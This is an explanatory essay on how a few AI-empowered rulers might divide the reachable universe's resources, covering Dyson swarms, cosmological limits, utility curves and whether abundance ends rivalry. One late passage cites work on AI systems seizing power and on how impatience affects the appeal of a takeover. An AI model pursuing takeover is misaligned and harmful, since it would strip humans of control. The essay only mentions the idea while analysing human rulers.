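# Dividing astronomical resources among rulers whose preferences never saturate

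## Who is dividing what

Some writers on the long-term future of artificial intelligence (AI) consider a world in which a handful of people hold all political power, and machines do the work that rulers once needed a population to do. These rulers would still have to settle who controls which part of the computers, the energy and, in the long run, the stars. The *endowment* is all the matter and energy that the rulers and their machines could ever reach and use, and a ruler's *share* is the fraction of it that the ruler controls. A tiny share would cover anything one person could consume, but rulers could still have reason to compete for more, because some people's preferences may have no point at which they have enough.

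### Rulers who need no one else

Rulers have always depended on many other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and workers can strike or leave, so even a dictator has had to keep enough of them content or afraid. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe how AI might end this dependence. They picture cheap, generally intelligent machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. They add that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without support from the wider elite or the public, and that the regime's members could then take a larger share of national output.

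They treat an extreme concentration of wealth and power as a salient possibility rather than a prediction. They consider it more likely during an AI transition than in ordinary times, but concede that they cannot fully justify even that comparison.

Suppose five people each command AI systems that mine, build, do research, police and fight. (This relies on the large assumption that the machines obey their owners.) None of the five needs the public's consent, but each has to fear the other four, because only they have machines that can threaten his own. Bostrom and colleagues use the word *singleton* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Five rulers who cannot get rid of one another are not a singleton, so they have to divide resources.

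Bostrom and colleagues give a reason why more people alive today might care about galaxies that a spacecraft would take a billion years to reach. If advanced AI soon brings extreme life extension, or a way to store a mind digitally, a ruler could see a real chance of still existing when the spacecraft arrives.

### From compute to energy to space

*Compute* is the processing capacity of computer chips. Once machines do the work, compute supplies both labour and research, so a ruler who doubles his chips roughly doubles his workforce. The chips need power. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, whose computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page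 ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first by computing capacity. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reported a lease for a planned campus about ten times the size of New Carlisle.

Growth of this kind eventually reaches the limits of what Earth can supply, and the obvious next source is the Sun. It gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, nearly 4 × 10^17 times what New Carlisle can draw. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how machines might capture most of that with a *Dyson swarm*, many separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In their model, the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. They dig up the planet, launch the material into space,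 make it into more collectors, and beam the extra power back to speed up the digging. The model assumes that a third of the captured sunlight arrives as useful energy, that a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material, and that each batch of material takes five years to become a working collector. Under these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four.

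The feedback loop behind the 31-year estimate matters more than whether the estimate is right. The estimate could be too long, since the five-year processing time looks slow for very capable machines. It could also be too short, because the model starts with a working automated industry on Mercury, and Armstrong and Sandberg leave open how to cool the planet's core while taking it apart.

The swarm can then power launches to other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a self-copying machine of 30 grams that would land on an asteroid or planet and build whatever its makers wanted, including more probes. In their plan, the probes would go straight from the Solar System to every galaxy within range. In the most energy-intensive version, which uses fusion rockets for braking, the whole launch would take six hours of the swarm's output. With a 500-ton machine it would take about 11,400 years,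 which is still short by astronomical standards.

Compute gives a ruler the labour and research to build an industry in space, and that industry captures the energy needed to send machines to other stars. A ruler who falls behind early therefore has reason to worry about every later stage.

### How much is within reach

The endowment is finite because space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts this limit, the event horizon, at 16.5 billion light years in present-day distance and calls the region inside it the *affectable universe*. It holds about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5% of those currently observable, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already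 crossed the event horizon. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates that radio signals sent from Earth will ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars.

These are upper limits for something that moves at the speed of light. Spacecraft are slower and can reach a much smaller volume, because that volume is proportional to the cube of the distance they can travel.

| Launch speed | Farthest reach (billion light years) | Galaxies in range | Source |
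|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 | 116 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | Armstrong and Sandberg |
| 100% (the limit) | 16.5 | about 20 billion | Ord |

Part of the jump in the last row occurs because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. They also assume that probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. Ord considers craft that stop along the way and speed up again. At half the speed of light, such a craft would get about 8 billion light years out, twice the distance in the table.

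Bostrom and colleagues cite an estimate of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, which draws on Armstrong and Sandberg's work. It is lower than Ord's because it allows for probes that travel below light speed. It also assumes that no other intelligent civilisation exists in the observable universe. If others exist and are expanding too, human machines will eventually run into theirs, and the endowment ends where they meet. Armstrong and Sandberg's main aim was to sharpen the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations. If spreading between galaxies is as easy as they argue, civilisations in millions of galaxies have had time to reach us. Their apparent absence is some evidence that there are none nearby, but it isn't conclusive. Ord points out that a patient civilisation could hold back visible activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn anyone.

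The figure of 16.5 billion light years also assumes that *dark energy*, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant over time. Recent measurements cast some doubt on this. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) covers data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, a large survey of galaxies, which show an apparent departure from constancy when combined with other observations. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) finds a preference for changing dark energy of roughly 3 to 4 standard deviations, which is suggestive but below the five that physicists usually want for a discovery. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated 20 observers in a universe where dark energy is constant on average, and one still inferred values consistent with the survey's. Ord considers three possibilities if dark energy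 does change. Under a mild departure, the endowment stays finite and about as large as before. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach, though most of the matter might have decayed by the time anyone arrived. In the opposite case, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

It is also unclear how much of the matter in range anyone could use. According to Ord, 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. Stars will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, while dropping matter into black holes would release 5.7% of its mass as energy. Estimates of the usable energy could therefore be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

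Ord calculates that a craft can travel at most 8.2 billion light years and still return or get a signal home. Only around 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. Machines sent to the other nine-tenths of reachable galaxies would have to act forever on the instructions they left with. A ruler who wants resources for his own use gains nothing from those galaxies, but one who wants as much of the universe as possible put to some purpose gains a great deal.

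### What delay costs

Every year the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year, and about three galaxies pass out of reach for good. Ord thinks this is mostly not a reason to hurry, since three galaxies are only about one part in 5 billion of the total. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the total, and waiting a billion years about 20%. A year's delay would make up for the loss if it made the spacecraft just one part in 5 billion faster, or improved the chance of success by the same proportion.

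The loss shrinks the rulers' shared endowment very slowly, so if they trusted one another, they could take thousands of years over the division and lose almost nothing. A ruler who expects a rival to launch first has a much stronger reason to rush, even though racing can waste some of the resources they are competing for.

### Amounts and shares

Suppose ruler *i* controls an amount *x_i* of resources, and all the rulers together control *X*. Ruler *i*'s share is *s_i* = *x_i* / *X*, and the shares add up to one. If growth multiplies every ruler's amount by a billion, it also multiplies *X* by a billion, so every share stays the same.

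Even a tiny share can be an enormous amount. One millionth of the lower estimate, 10^18 stars, is a trillion stars, about four times as many as the Milky Way holds. All the rulers can therefore gain in amount at once, and even a ruler with a very small share ends up richer than anyone in history. Their shares, however, always add up to 100%, so if one ruler goes from 20% to 30%, the others together lose ten percentage points, however large the total has become. Dividing shares is therefore *constant-sum* ("zero-sum" in common speech).

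Nobody knows today whether 10% of the cosmos means 10^17 stars or 10^22, but a ruler can know that it is half of another ruler's 20%. Rulers may therefore find it natural to argue about shares long before they know how much there is to divide.

### Does an early lead last?

The worry about early leads comes from simple arithmetic. If two rulers' industries both double every *d* years and one starts *T* years earlier, its industry stays 2^(*T*/*d*) times as large as the other's while both keep growing. Growth stops when there is no more sunlight to capture, and the ratio then stays fixed.

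How much a head start matters depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm grows from one square kilometre to a complete shell around the Sun in about 55 doublings. This takes some 36 years, counting the time to process the last of the material, so the swarm doubles roughly every eight months. At that pace, a leader with a one-year head start gets about 74% of the Sun's output. With the same head start, the leader would get about 53% if industry in space doubled every five years, and practically all of it if industry doubled every month.

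Bostrom and colleagues write that in some scenarios, the first to build superintelligent AI gets an advantage so decisive that it could wholly determine the future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also expects lasting path-dependence soon, meaning that early decisions would keep shaping what happens much later, because of greater control over the future and less disruption. A lead might also widen on its own if the larger industry grows faster, since more compute allows more research and so better machines.

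There are several reasons for doubt. A year may be an unrealistically long head start between rulers who have similar technology and watch one another closely, since none would knowingly let a rival's industry double without responding. Small differences in growth rate also matter more than they seem to. A ruler who starts a year late but whose industry doubles every seven months catches up in seven years with a rival whose industry doubles every eight. Bostrom and colleagues warn of concentration, but they also describe what they call *permutation*, in which fast and unpredictable technical change reshuffles the ranking and an upstart can displace even a well-diversified leader. Collectors close to the Sun also shade those farther out, which favors whoever builds there first, but only until someone else builds closer in.

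The step from the Sun to the galaxies weakens the link further, because launching probes takes so little energy. A ruler with 1% of the swarm would need 25 days to launch a fusion-braked probe to every galaxy in range. On a journey of a billion light years, a craft that is faster by one part in ten million makes up for leaving a century late. The leader's best chance of turning a share of the Sun into the same share of the galaxies is probably to use most of the Sun's power to stop the others from launching. Once their probes are out, the outcome depends on whether the first machines to reach a galaxy can keep out later ones, and nobody knows whether they could.

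## Preferences that level off and preferences that do not

How hard a ruler pushes for a larger share depends on how much he values additional resources. If he wants a long and comfortable life, the first star is worth an enormous amount to him and the billionth probably nothing. If he wants as many happy people as possible to exist, the billionth star may be worth as much as the first. Economists and philosophers measure this difference by the risks each person would take.

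### Measuring wants by risk

*Utility* is a score for how much someone wants an outcome. On a ruler's scale, a single star scores 0 and the whole endowment scores 1. To score a holding in between, say 10^15 stars, we offer him a choice between that holding for certain and a gamble that gives him everything if he wins and one star if he loses. He keeps the sure holding if the chance of winning is tiny, and gambles if winning is nearly certain. At some chance in between, he doesn't care which he gets. If that chance is 70%, then 10^15 stars have a utility of 0.7 for him.

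Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill score whole futures in the same way in *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays from the research organisation Forethought. Their scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best future humanity could feasibly reach.

The method works only if a ruler's preferences meet consistency conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s. He must be able to compare any two prospects, and he can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If he ranks B between A and C, he must consider some gamble on A and C exactly as good as B. Mixing the same third possibility into two prospects also can't change which of them he prefers. If he meets these conditions, he always picks the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average score. Real people break the conditions fairly often, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that on some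 moral views certain outcomes can't be compared at all, so the types of ruler defined here are idealisations.

Utility in this sense describes the gambles a ruler would accept, not how happy the ruler would be. A ruler might feel no happier owning twenty galaxies than ten, and still risk a great deal to get the other ten.

### Three main types and a rarer one

A *linear ruler* values each extra unit of resources as much as the one before, without limit. If the endowment is 10^20 stars, the top of the range that Bostrom and colleagues cite, half the stars score 0.5 for him and a tenth score 0.1.

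A *logarithmic ruler* values each doubling of resources equally, so he always wants more but cares less and less about each additional unit. Going from one star to an endowment of 10^20 stars takes about 66 doublings, so the last doubling, from half the endowment to all of it, adds only 1.5% of the total gain in value. If one star scores 0 and the whole endowment scores 1, half the endowment scores 0.985. He would therefore give up a sure half only for a better than 98.5% chance of everything, if losing the gamble left him with one star.

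A *satiable ruler* gains nothing or almost nothing from resources beyond some amount, called his *satiation point*. If his satiation point is a billion stars, the other 99,999,999,999 billion are of little or no use to him.

Each ruler can choose between a sure holding and a fair coin flip that gives him everything on heads and leaves him with one star on tails. The last column of the table shows the sure holding he would value as much as the flip, so he accepts anything larger and refuses anything smaller.

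| Ruler | Utility of *x* stars (before rescaling to run from 0 to 1) | Score of a sure half | Sure holding worth as much as the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | *x* | 0.5 | 5 × 10^19 stars, half of everything |
| Logarithmic | ln *x* | 0.985 | 10^10 stars |
| Satiable, with a satiation point of 10^9 | *x* up to 10^9, then flat | 1 | 5 × 10^8 stars |
| Risk-seeking | *x*² | 0.25 | 7.1 × 10^19 stars, 71% of everything |

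The logarithmic ruler settles for 10^10 stars, about a twenty-fifth of the Milky Way, because that is halfway between 1 and 10^20, counting in doublings. The linear ruler wants 5 billion times as many.

This contrast depends heavily on how much tails would leave the ruler. If it left the logarithmic ruler with nothing, his utility would fall without limit, and no chance of winning short of certainty would tempt him. If it left him with a tenth of the endowment, he would accept a sure 32% instead of the flip, while the linear ruler would need 55%. If it left him with half, he would need 71%, against 75% for the linear ruler. So a logarithmic ruler is extremely cautious when he could lose nearly everything, but not very different from a linear one when he is gambling with a modest part of what he holds.

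The risk-seeking ruler in the last row prefers a gamble on everything to a guaranteed half. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an online essay, calls such an agent convex because its utility curve bends upward, while a concave agent's curve bends down. The essay treats the shape of the curve and the attitude to risk as equivalent. Its main example is an agent whose utility doubles with every extra unit. A ruler with that preference over stars would stake his entire empire on a one-in-a-trillion chance of 40 more stars. In one of the essay's stories, such an agent holds almost the whole world and loses it by attacking a single townhouse, with a plan that has a one-in-80-billion chance of working.

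Commenters on the essay disagree about how common such agents would be. Some expect a convex agent to keep gambling until it has nothing, so powerful ones would almost never exist. Another replies that an agent needs somebody to gamble against, and that after winning everything it would have no reason to go on. I think a ruler of this type is unlikely because few human wants get stronger as they are satisfied.

 

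MacAskill and Moorhouse set such views aside too. They call these views "ultra-fanatical" because someone who held one would accept a high risk of extinction for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

### Cases that blur the types

Suppose a ruler's satiation point is 10^22 stars but the endowment is only 10^20. He can never reach that point, and he values each additional star as much as the one before, so in practice he is a linear ruler. Estimates of the endowment run from 10^18 to 10^23 stars, so a ruler with a satiation point of 10^20 could be easy or impossible to satisfy. The number of rivals also matters. If five rulers split 10^20 stars equally, each gets 2 × 10^19, and anyone with a higher satiation point still wants part of somebody else's share.

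Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought draw a similar distinction in ethics. They call a moral view *bounded* if no possible world can have more than some fixed amount of value, and *unbounded* otherwise. An unbounded linear view is so demanding that an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because there are 20 billion galaxies to fill.

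How modest a bounded view is depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. For example, suppose that civilisations elsewhere already fill 10^30 stars, and that this takes the universe halfway to its maximum value. Even if humanity then fills another 10^20 stars, the last is worth only about one ten-billionth less than the first. A ruler with this view behaves like a linear ruler despite believing that value has a ceiling.

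The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. If that limit is low enough, a ruler with this view is satiable. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such views have serious problems. For example, they can favour a prospect that is no more likely than another to reach any given level of total goodness, and less likely to reach some levels, merely because of how much of the result humanity brings about.

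Someone whose preferences level off can count good and bad things in two ways. Suppose *n* units of good are worth *n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than 1, and *n* units of bad are worth −*n*/(*n* + 1). One world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and none of bad. Someone who subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula gets 0.90 for the first world and 0.83 for the second, and prefers the first. Someone who applies the formula to good and bad separately gets 0.41 and 0.83, and prefers the second.

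If happiness and misery are counted separately, and one happy star system is enough to get more than halfway to the upper limit, then one miserable star system is enough to get more than halfway to the lower limit, even among 10^22 happy ones. A ruler with this view would soon have all the stars he wanted for his own projects, but he would care a great deal about what other rulers did with theirs. He might want control over distant galaxies just to keep anyone from mistreating people there.

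A ruler who wants only to have more than the others doesn't fit any of the types, because his utility depends on his rivals' holdings as well as his own. With one rival, 51% of the endowment is as good to him as 100%, and 49% is as bad as nothing. He gains nothing if the endowment doubles, and he would rather have ten stars to his rival's five than 40 to his rival's 60. A ruler who cares about the size of his share behaves exactly like a linear ruler when the endowment is fixed, but he too gains nothing from growth that leaves the shares unchanged.

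Discounting the far future also changes what a ruler wants. Suppose he values every star equally once it is in use, but counts each year 2% less than the year before. Everything that happens more than 500 years from now is then worth about 0.2% of one present year of the same quality, however long it lasts. A star 1,000 light years away would take at least 1,000 years to reach, so it is worth less than two billionths of a star in use today. There is roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years near the Sun. If space continued at that density forever, all its stars together would be worth about as much to him as 12,000 stars delivered immediately.

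So this ruler cares intensely about the Solar System and hardly at all about other galaxies. He is in much more of a hurry than Ord's figures suggest he should be, because each year of delay reduces the value to him of everything he is waiting for by 2%.

The case that matters most is a mixture. Suppose a ruler's utility from *x* stars is

*u*(*x*) = ln *x* + *x*/10^12.

The value of one more star is then 1/*x* + 1/10^12. The two parts are equal at 10^12 stars. At 10^9 stars the logarithmic part supplies 99.9% of the value of the next star, and at 10^15 stars the linear part supplies 99.9%.

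Small stakes would not reveal the linear part of the mixed ruler's preferences. Offered a coin flip between one star and 10^11 stars, a purely logarithmic ruler would accept a guaranteed 316,000 stars instead, and the mixed ruler would accept about 332,000. Both rulers' preferences appear to level off quickly. If the larger prize is 10^20 stars, the logarithmic ruler would still accept 10^10, but the mixed ruler would demand half the prize, just as a linear ruler would. His preferences change at 10^12 stars, which is only a hundred-millionth of that prize.

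### Why a ruler might be linear

Some linear preferences are selfish. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might also want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or to fill them with shrines to himself.

Living longer is probably the weakest of these reasons to want many stars, at least for one person with a human body's needs. The Sun will give off around 10^44 joules over its lifetime. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, so that energy would last one person about 4 × 10^34 years, if anyone could store it. A ruler who wants a second star to live longer has to care about years beyond that. A much larger mind would use energy faster, which is a better reason to want more stars, and wanting copies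 of oneself is a better reason still. The Sun's output could run about 4 × 10^24 human bodies at once, so a ruler who wants as many copies as possible would use all of one star's output immediately and want another star.

Ethical views can also make a ruler's preferences linear in resources. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, so twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good. Twice as many lives need about twice as many resources, so a ruler who holds this view values resources linearly. A ruler who only wants the people alive today to flourish could probably be satisfied with relatively few resources.

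Many people find the linear version hard to accept once they see which gambles it favours. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a wonderful society that never leaves the Solar System. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of filling the reachable universe with the best possible civilisation, with extinction otherwise, is far better than having that society for certain. A linear view also favours less extreme gambles, such as a 10% chance of 20 such societies, with extinction otherwise, over a guarantee of one. People who refuse these gambles have some reason to think that their own values level off, though the refusal doesn't show where.

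The most general argument is that as people get richer, a preference too weak to affect their behaviour today can end up determining how they spend almost everything. Suppose a ruler divides his stars between himself and some project, and values *c* stars for himself at ln *c* and *y* stars for the project at *y*/10^12. An extra star for himself is then worth 1/*c*, while an extra star for the project is always worth 1/10^12. When he has one star, an extra star is worth a trillion times more to him if he spends it on himself, so he spends everything on himself until he has 10^12 stars. Every star after that goes to the project. The project gets 90% of his stars if he has 10^13, and 99.999999% if he has 10^20.

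Forethought's essay applies this to altruism. Most people's selfish wants fade quickly as they satisfy them, while their altruistic wants fade slowly or not at all, so very rich people should end up spending almost everything on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that most resources would go to whichever wants fade most slowly, but they see no guarantee that those wants would be altruistic. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* offers a more hopeful guess, that human utility becomes linear at extreme wealth because altruism takes over once people have improved their own surroundings as much as they can.

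Current billionaires don't offer much support for the hopeful version. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that is $800 billion a year, of which billionaires give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller proportion. But this is weak evidence about whether billionaires have linear preferences. The other 94% includes money they reinvest, and a person could reinvest because he wants power without limit, because he plans to give the money away later, or because he has run out of things to buy.

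Moorhouse and MacAskill also think that reflection aided by superintelligent AI might make linear views more common. They don't explain in detail why, and they give several reasons why reflection might change less than one would hope. People might refuse to act on conclusions they find alien, or choose AI advisers who already agree with them, as politicians now do with human advisers. People may also be able to alter their own minds, which could move a ruler toward or away from linear views. But a linear ruler would have a strong reason not to make himself satiable, since he would then stop pursuing everything he now wants.

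Patience could also favour linear rulers over time. People who don't discount the future save more, so their holdings grow faster, and someone with large plans for the distant future has more reason to be patient. But if the rulers divide the endowment early and the division lasts, the patient ones won't have had long to build up larger holdings.

Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are about ten times as common among people with approximately linear preferences as in the general population. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of everyone does. Five rulers drawn at random from such a population would include at least one with linear preferences 41% of the time and at least two 8% of the time. But people who end up ruling the world are not a random draw, and they are probably much harder to satisfy than average.

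### How much people say they want

The best direct evidence that many people have enough at some point comes from surveys. *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) reports a survey in which 7,860 people in 42 community samples imagined their absolutely ideal life and said how much money they wanted in it. The choices ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, and the top amount would have made them the richest person in the world (CUSP, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*). Fewer than 25% chose it. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough, and in some countries the usual answer was as low as $1 million (Cosmos, *who wants to be a billionaire*). For a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78, $1 million is $25,000 a year (Quartz, *how much money would you need to live your ideal life*).

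These modest amounts suggest that most people are satiable when they think about their own lives. But the question was about a personal ideal life, so it probably missed anything people might want for strangers, for a religion, or for the far future. The money was also hypothetical, and some people may have been embarrassed to ask for $100 billion. On the other hand, choosing the top amount doesn't show that someone's wants are unlimited, because they could level off at $200 billion.

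Economists who responded to the survey pointed to work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues, who used a large US study that ran from 1975 to 1991 to argue that new wants replace old ones as people get richer. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno examined the full dataset of 11,865 people and argued that the earlier claim relied on highly selective parts of it. The dispute matters a lot for rulers because, if wants keep growing with wealth, someone who says today that $10 million is enough may say at 10^12 stars that he needs 10^13. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar pattern, in which people reach a state they expected to be nearly perfect and then notice how much better it could be.

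Economists often use a logarithmic curve as a first approximation of how people value income. On that curve, an extra $1,000 is worth ten times as much to someone with an income of $20,000 a year as to someone with $200,000. It is useful for comparing incomes like these, but tiny errors in the approximation become enormous at the scale of the endowment.

Suppose that the value of the next star falls in proportion to 1/*x*^η, where *x* is the number of stars a ruler holds and *η* (eta) measures how fast the value falls. The logarithmic ruler has *η* = 1, so each doubling of his holding halves the value of the next star. A doubling cuts it by 53% if *η* is 1.1 and by 46% if *η* is 0.9. Those differences would be hard to pick out in surveys of income. However, the ruler with *η* = 1.1 would accept about 930 stars in place of the coin flip between 10^20 stars and one star, while the ruler with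 *η* = 0.9 would require about 10^17.

The endowment is also far beyond the range of the evidence. The survey's choices span seven powers of ten, while the Sun alone produces around 2 × 10^13 times as much power as humanity uses today, and the endowment might contain 10^20 stars. A preference like the mixed ruler's would not show up at any level of wealth that anyone has ever had.

Surveys also describe people who depend on others. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people have strong practical reasons to conform in their actions and professed values, and that this pressure often changes what they believe. A ruler who needs nobody loses most of those reasons, though he may still have reason to mislead rivals about what he wants. His survey answers from when he still needed other people's approval would be weak evidence of what he'd do with a galaxy.

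## The argument that abundance does not end the rivalry

Suppose two linear rulers split an endowment of 10^20 stars evenly. Each gets about 200 million times as many stars as the Milky Way holds, and each still values the other's half exactly as much as his own. The argument that growth can't end this rivalry has three premises:

1. The endowment is finite, so the rulers have a fixed total to divide.
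2. At least two of the rulers are linear, and neither of them discounts the future.
3. Each of the two values only what happens with his own share.

If these two are the only rulers and one holds *x* of the *X* stars, that ruler scores *x*/*X* and the other scores 1 − *x*/*X*. Any gain for one is therefore an equal loss for the other, whether *X* is 10^18 or 10^23.

### Why abundance might be enough

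The opposing argument starts from the premise that most wants would become cheap to satisfy. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, that would cost about $300 trillion, several times world output that year. If output grew 50- to 75-fold, or about six doublings, the payments would take only 5% of it. They cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that an economy run by machines as capable as people could double every year or even every month.

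Bostrom and colleagues then compare a poor state with an extremely rich one. Whether the poor state gives 0.1% of its output in foreign aid or nothing hardly matters, because neither would do much. If the rich state could give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1%, the difference between 0.1% and nothing would be enormous, while the difference between 1% and 10% might hardly matter. Similarly, a planner who cares mostly about cheap meat and only slightly about animals allows factory farming at a low level of wealth but discourages it at some higher level, however slight his concern for animals. They call this minimal generosity *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny positive quantity. In a very rich world, they argue, making sure that generosity isn't zero matters more than raising its average level.

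This is a good reason to think that abundance could satisfy people who want little, if someone powerful cares about them even slightly. Abundance does much less to reconcile the powerful with one another. After two linear rulers have given away 0.1% of the endowment, they still have to divide the other 99.9%, and their interests in it conflict as much as before. Bostrom and colleagues limit their claim to values with diminishing returns, which a linear ruler's values do not have.

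In *Paretotopian goal alignment* (2024), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce greed and conflict even when dividing those resources is constant-sum. He made the same case in a 2018 talk, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, where he assumed for illustration that people value resources logarithmically.

Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up with less than a third of what it started with. If the total grows a thousandfold and one party takes 90%, the other still has 200 times what it started with. Drexler concludes that a party that tries to take everything gains little if it succeeds and provokes a conflict in which it could lose a great deal, so its best plan is to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to everyone.

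To see how far this depends on the logarithmic assumption, suppose that one of the two rulers can either accept half of the enlarged total or try to seize 90% of it. If he tries and fails, the conflict prevents the growth, and he keeps only what he holds today. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which he would try.

| Growth of the total | Linear ruler | Logarithmic ruler |
|---|---|---|
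| 1.5 times | 29% | 41% |
| 10 times | 53% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 56% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 times | 56% | 96% |

Growth also makes the linear ruler more careful, because he has more to lose, but only up to a point. Once the total is huge, half of it is worth five-ninths as much to him as 90% of it, so he will try to take the 90% whenever his chance of success is better than about 56%. Further growth doesn't change that threshold, while the logarithmic ruler's keeps rising toward 100%.

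Timing also matters. Going from 50% to 90% of the resources is worth the same to a logarithmic ruler at any scale, because it always multiplies his holding by 1.8. That gain is small compared with the gain from growth, but the comparison no longer matters once the growth is secure. If failure would then cost him nine-tenths of his holding, he would need about an 80% chance of success to try for 90%, whether he and his rival share a thousand stars or 10^20.

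The 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges that its argument requires decision-makers to face what is in effect a single choice about a large expansion, because a series of small choices would not have the same effect. A footnote adds that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million, although a logarithmic curve treats the two doublings as equal. If rulers are like most people, abundance would calm them more than the logarithmic model implies. But the example concerns money for personal consumption, where wants are most likely to level off.

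### Testing the premises

The first premise is probably true if dark energy behaves as expected. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, predicts that even the reachable resources will shrink over time, as black holes evaporate and protons perhaps decay. For the argument to work, the total must be finite and must also stay the same however the rulers divide it.

The premise that one ruler's gain is another's loss clearly doesn't hold in the early stages. Humanity uses a minute fraction of the Sun's output, so two rulers could both expand for a long time without taking anything from each other. They could also shrink the total by fighting. The post *Is the far future inevitably zero sum* describes a world in which the premise would hold almost exactly. In that world, agents have divided the whole physical universe, each uses its territory as well as possible for its own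 ends, and technology can't improve any further.

Rulers would have to make their first agreements long before they reached such a state, but the early period of growth eases the rivalry less than it seems to. A linear ruler who doesn't discount the future cares about the final amount he will control. The years in which everyone is expanding are a tiny part of the total, so they matter to him mostly because they might affect his final share. Waste is a more serious exception, because a war that destroys stars leaves less for both rulers.

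The second premise is the most doubtful, since nobody knows how many rulers would be linear. A rough guess in Forethought's essay implied that about one person in ten might be. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of that essay, warns that many groups might start to value resources linearly after superintelligence, because they would already have satisfied the wants that level off. The mixed ruler is an example, because his preferences turn linear only at 10^12 stars. Abundance could therefore create rivals out of rulers who weren't rivals before.

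The rivalry depends less on the condition about discounting than it appears to. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which discusses AI systems that might seize power, points out that most kinds of impatience make a takeover less attractive, especially if much of its value fades before it pays off. Impatience would likewise make a ruler less inclined to fight over distant galaxies. But two linear rulers who discount the future would still both want the Solar System, so discounting would move their rivalry there rather than end it.

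The third premise fits a ruler who wants stars for himself or for monuments to himself. It fits less well if he wants something done in the world and doesn't mind who does it. Even two rulers with different aims can sometimes find exchanges or shared uses that suit both. Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought think large gains from such arrangements are especially unlikely between linear rulers who don't discount the future. If each has a very particular idea of the best use of a star, a compromise use will probably be far from the best for either.

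### When the shape of the curve matters

Two logarithmic rulers dividing a fixed endowment are rivals, just as two linear rulers would be, because a larger share for one means a smaller share for the other. A logarithmic ruler prefers 51% of the endowment to 50%, and 50% to 49%, and would rank all possible shares in the same order as a linear ruler. The shape of a ruler's utility curve makes no difference even when the ruler must use up stars to get a larger share, as long as the number of stars used and the result are certain, because both kinds of ruler compare only what they would hold at the end.

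The utility curves start to matter when the outcome is uncertain. In *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) call a game *adversarial* if one player prefers one outcome to another exactly when the other player prefers the reverse. They prove a general version of a claim that game theorists had long relied on, that if two players have opposite preferences over all gambles as well as all sure outcomes, one player's utility is the negative of the other's, apart from a change of scale. They also point out that opposite preferences over sure outcomes don't generally imply opposite preferences over gambles.

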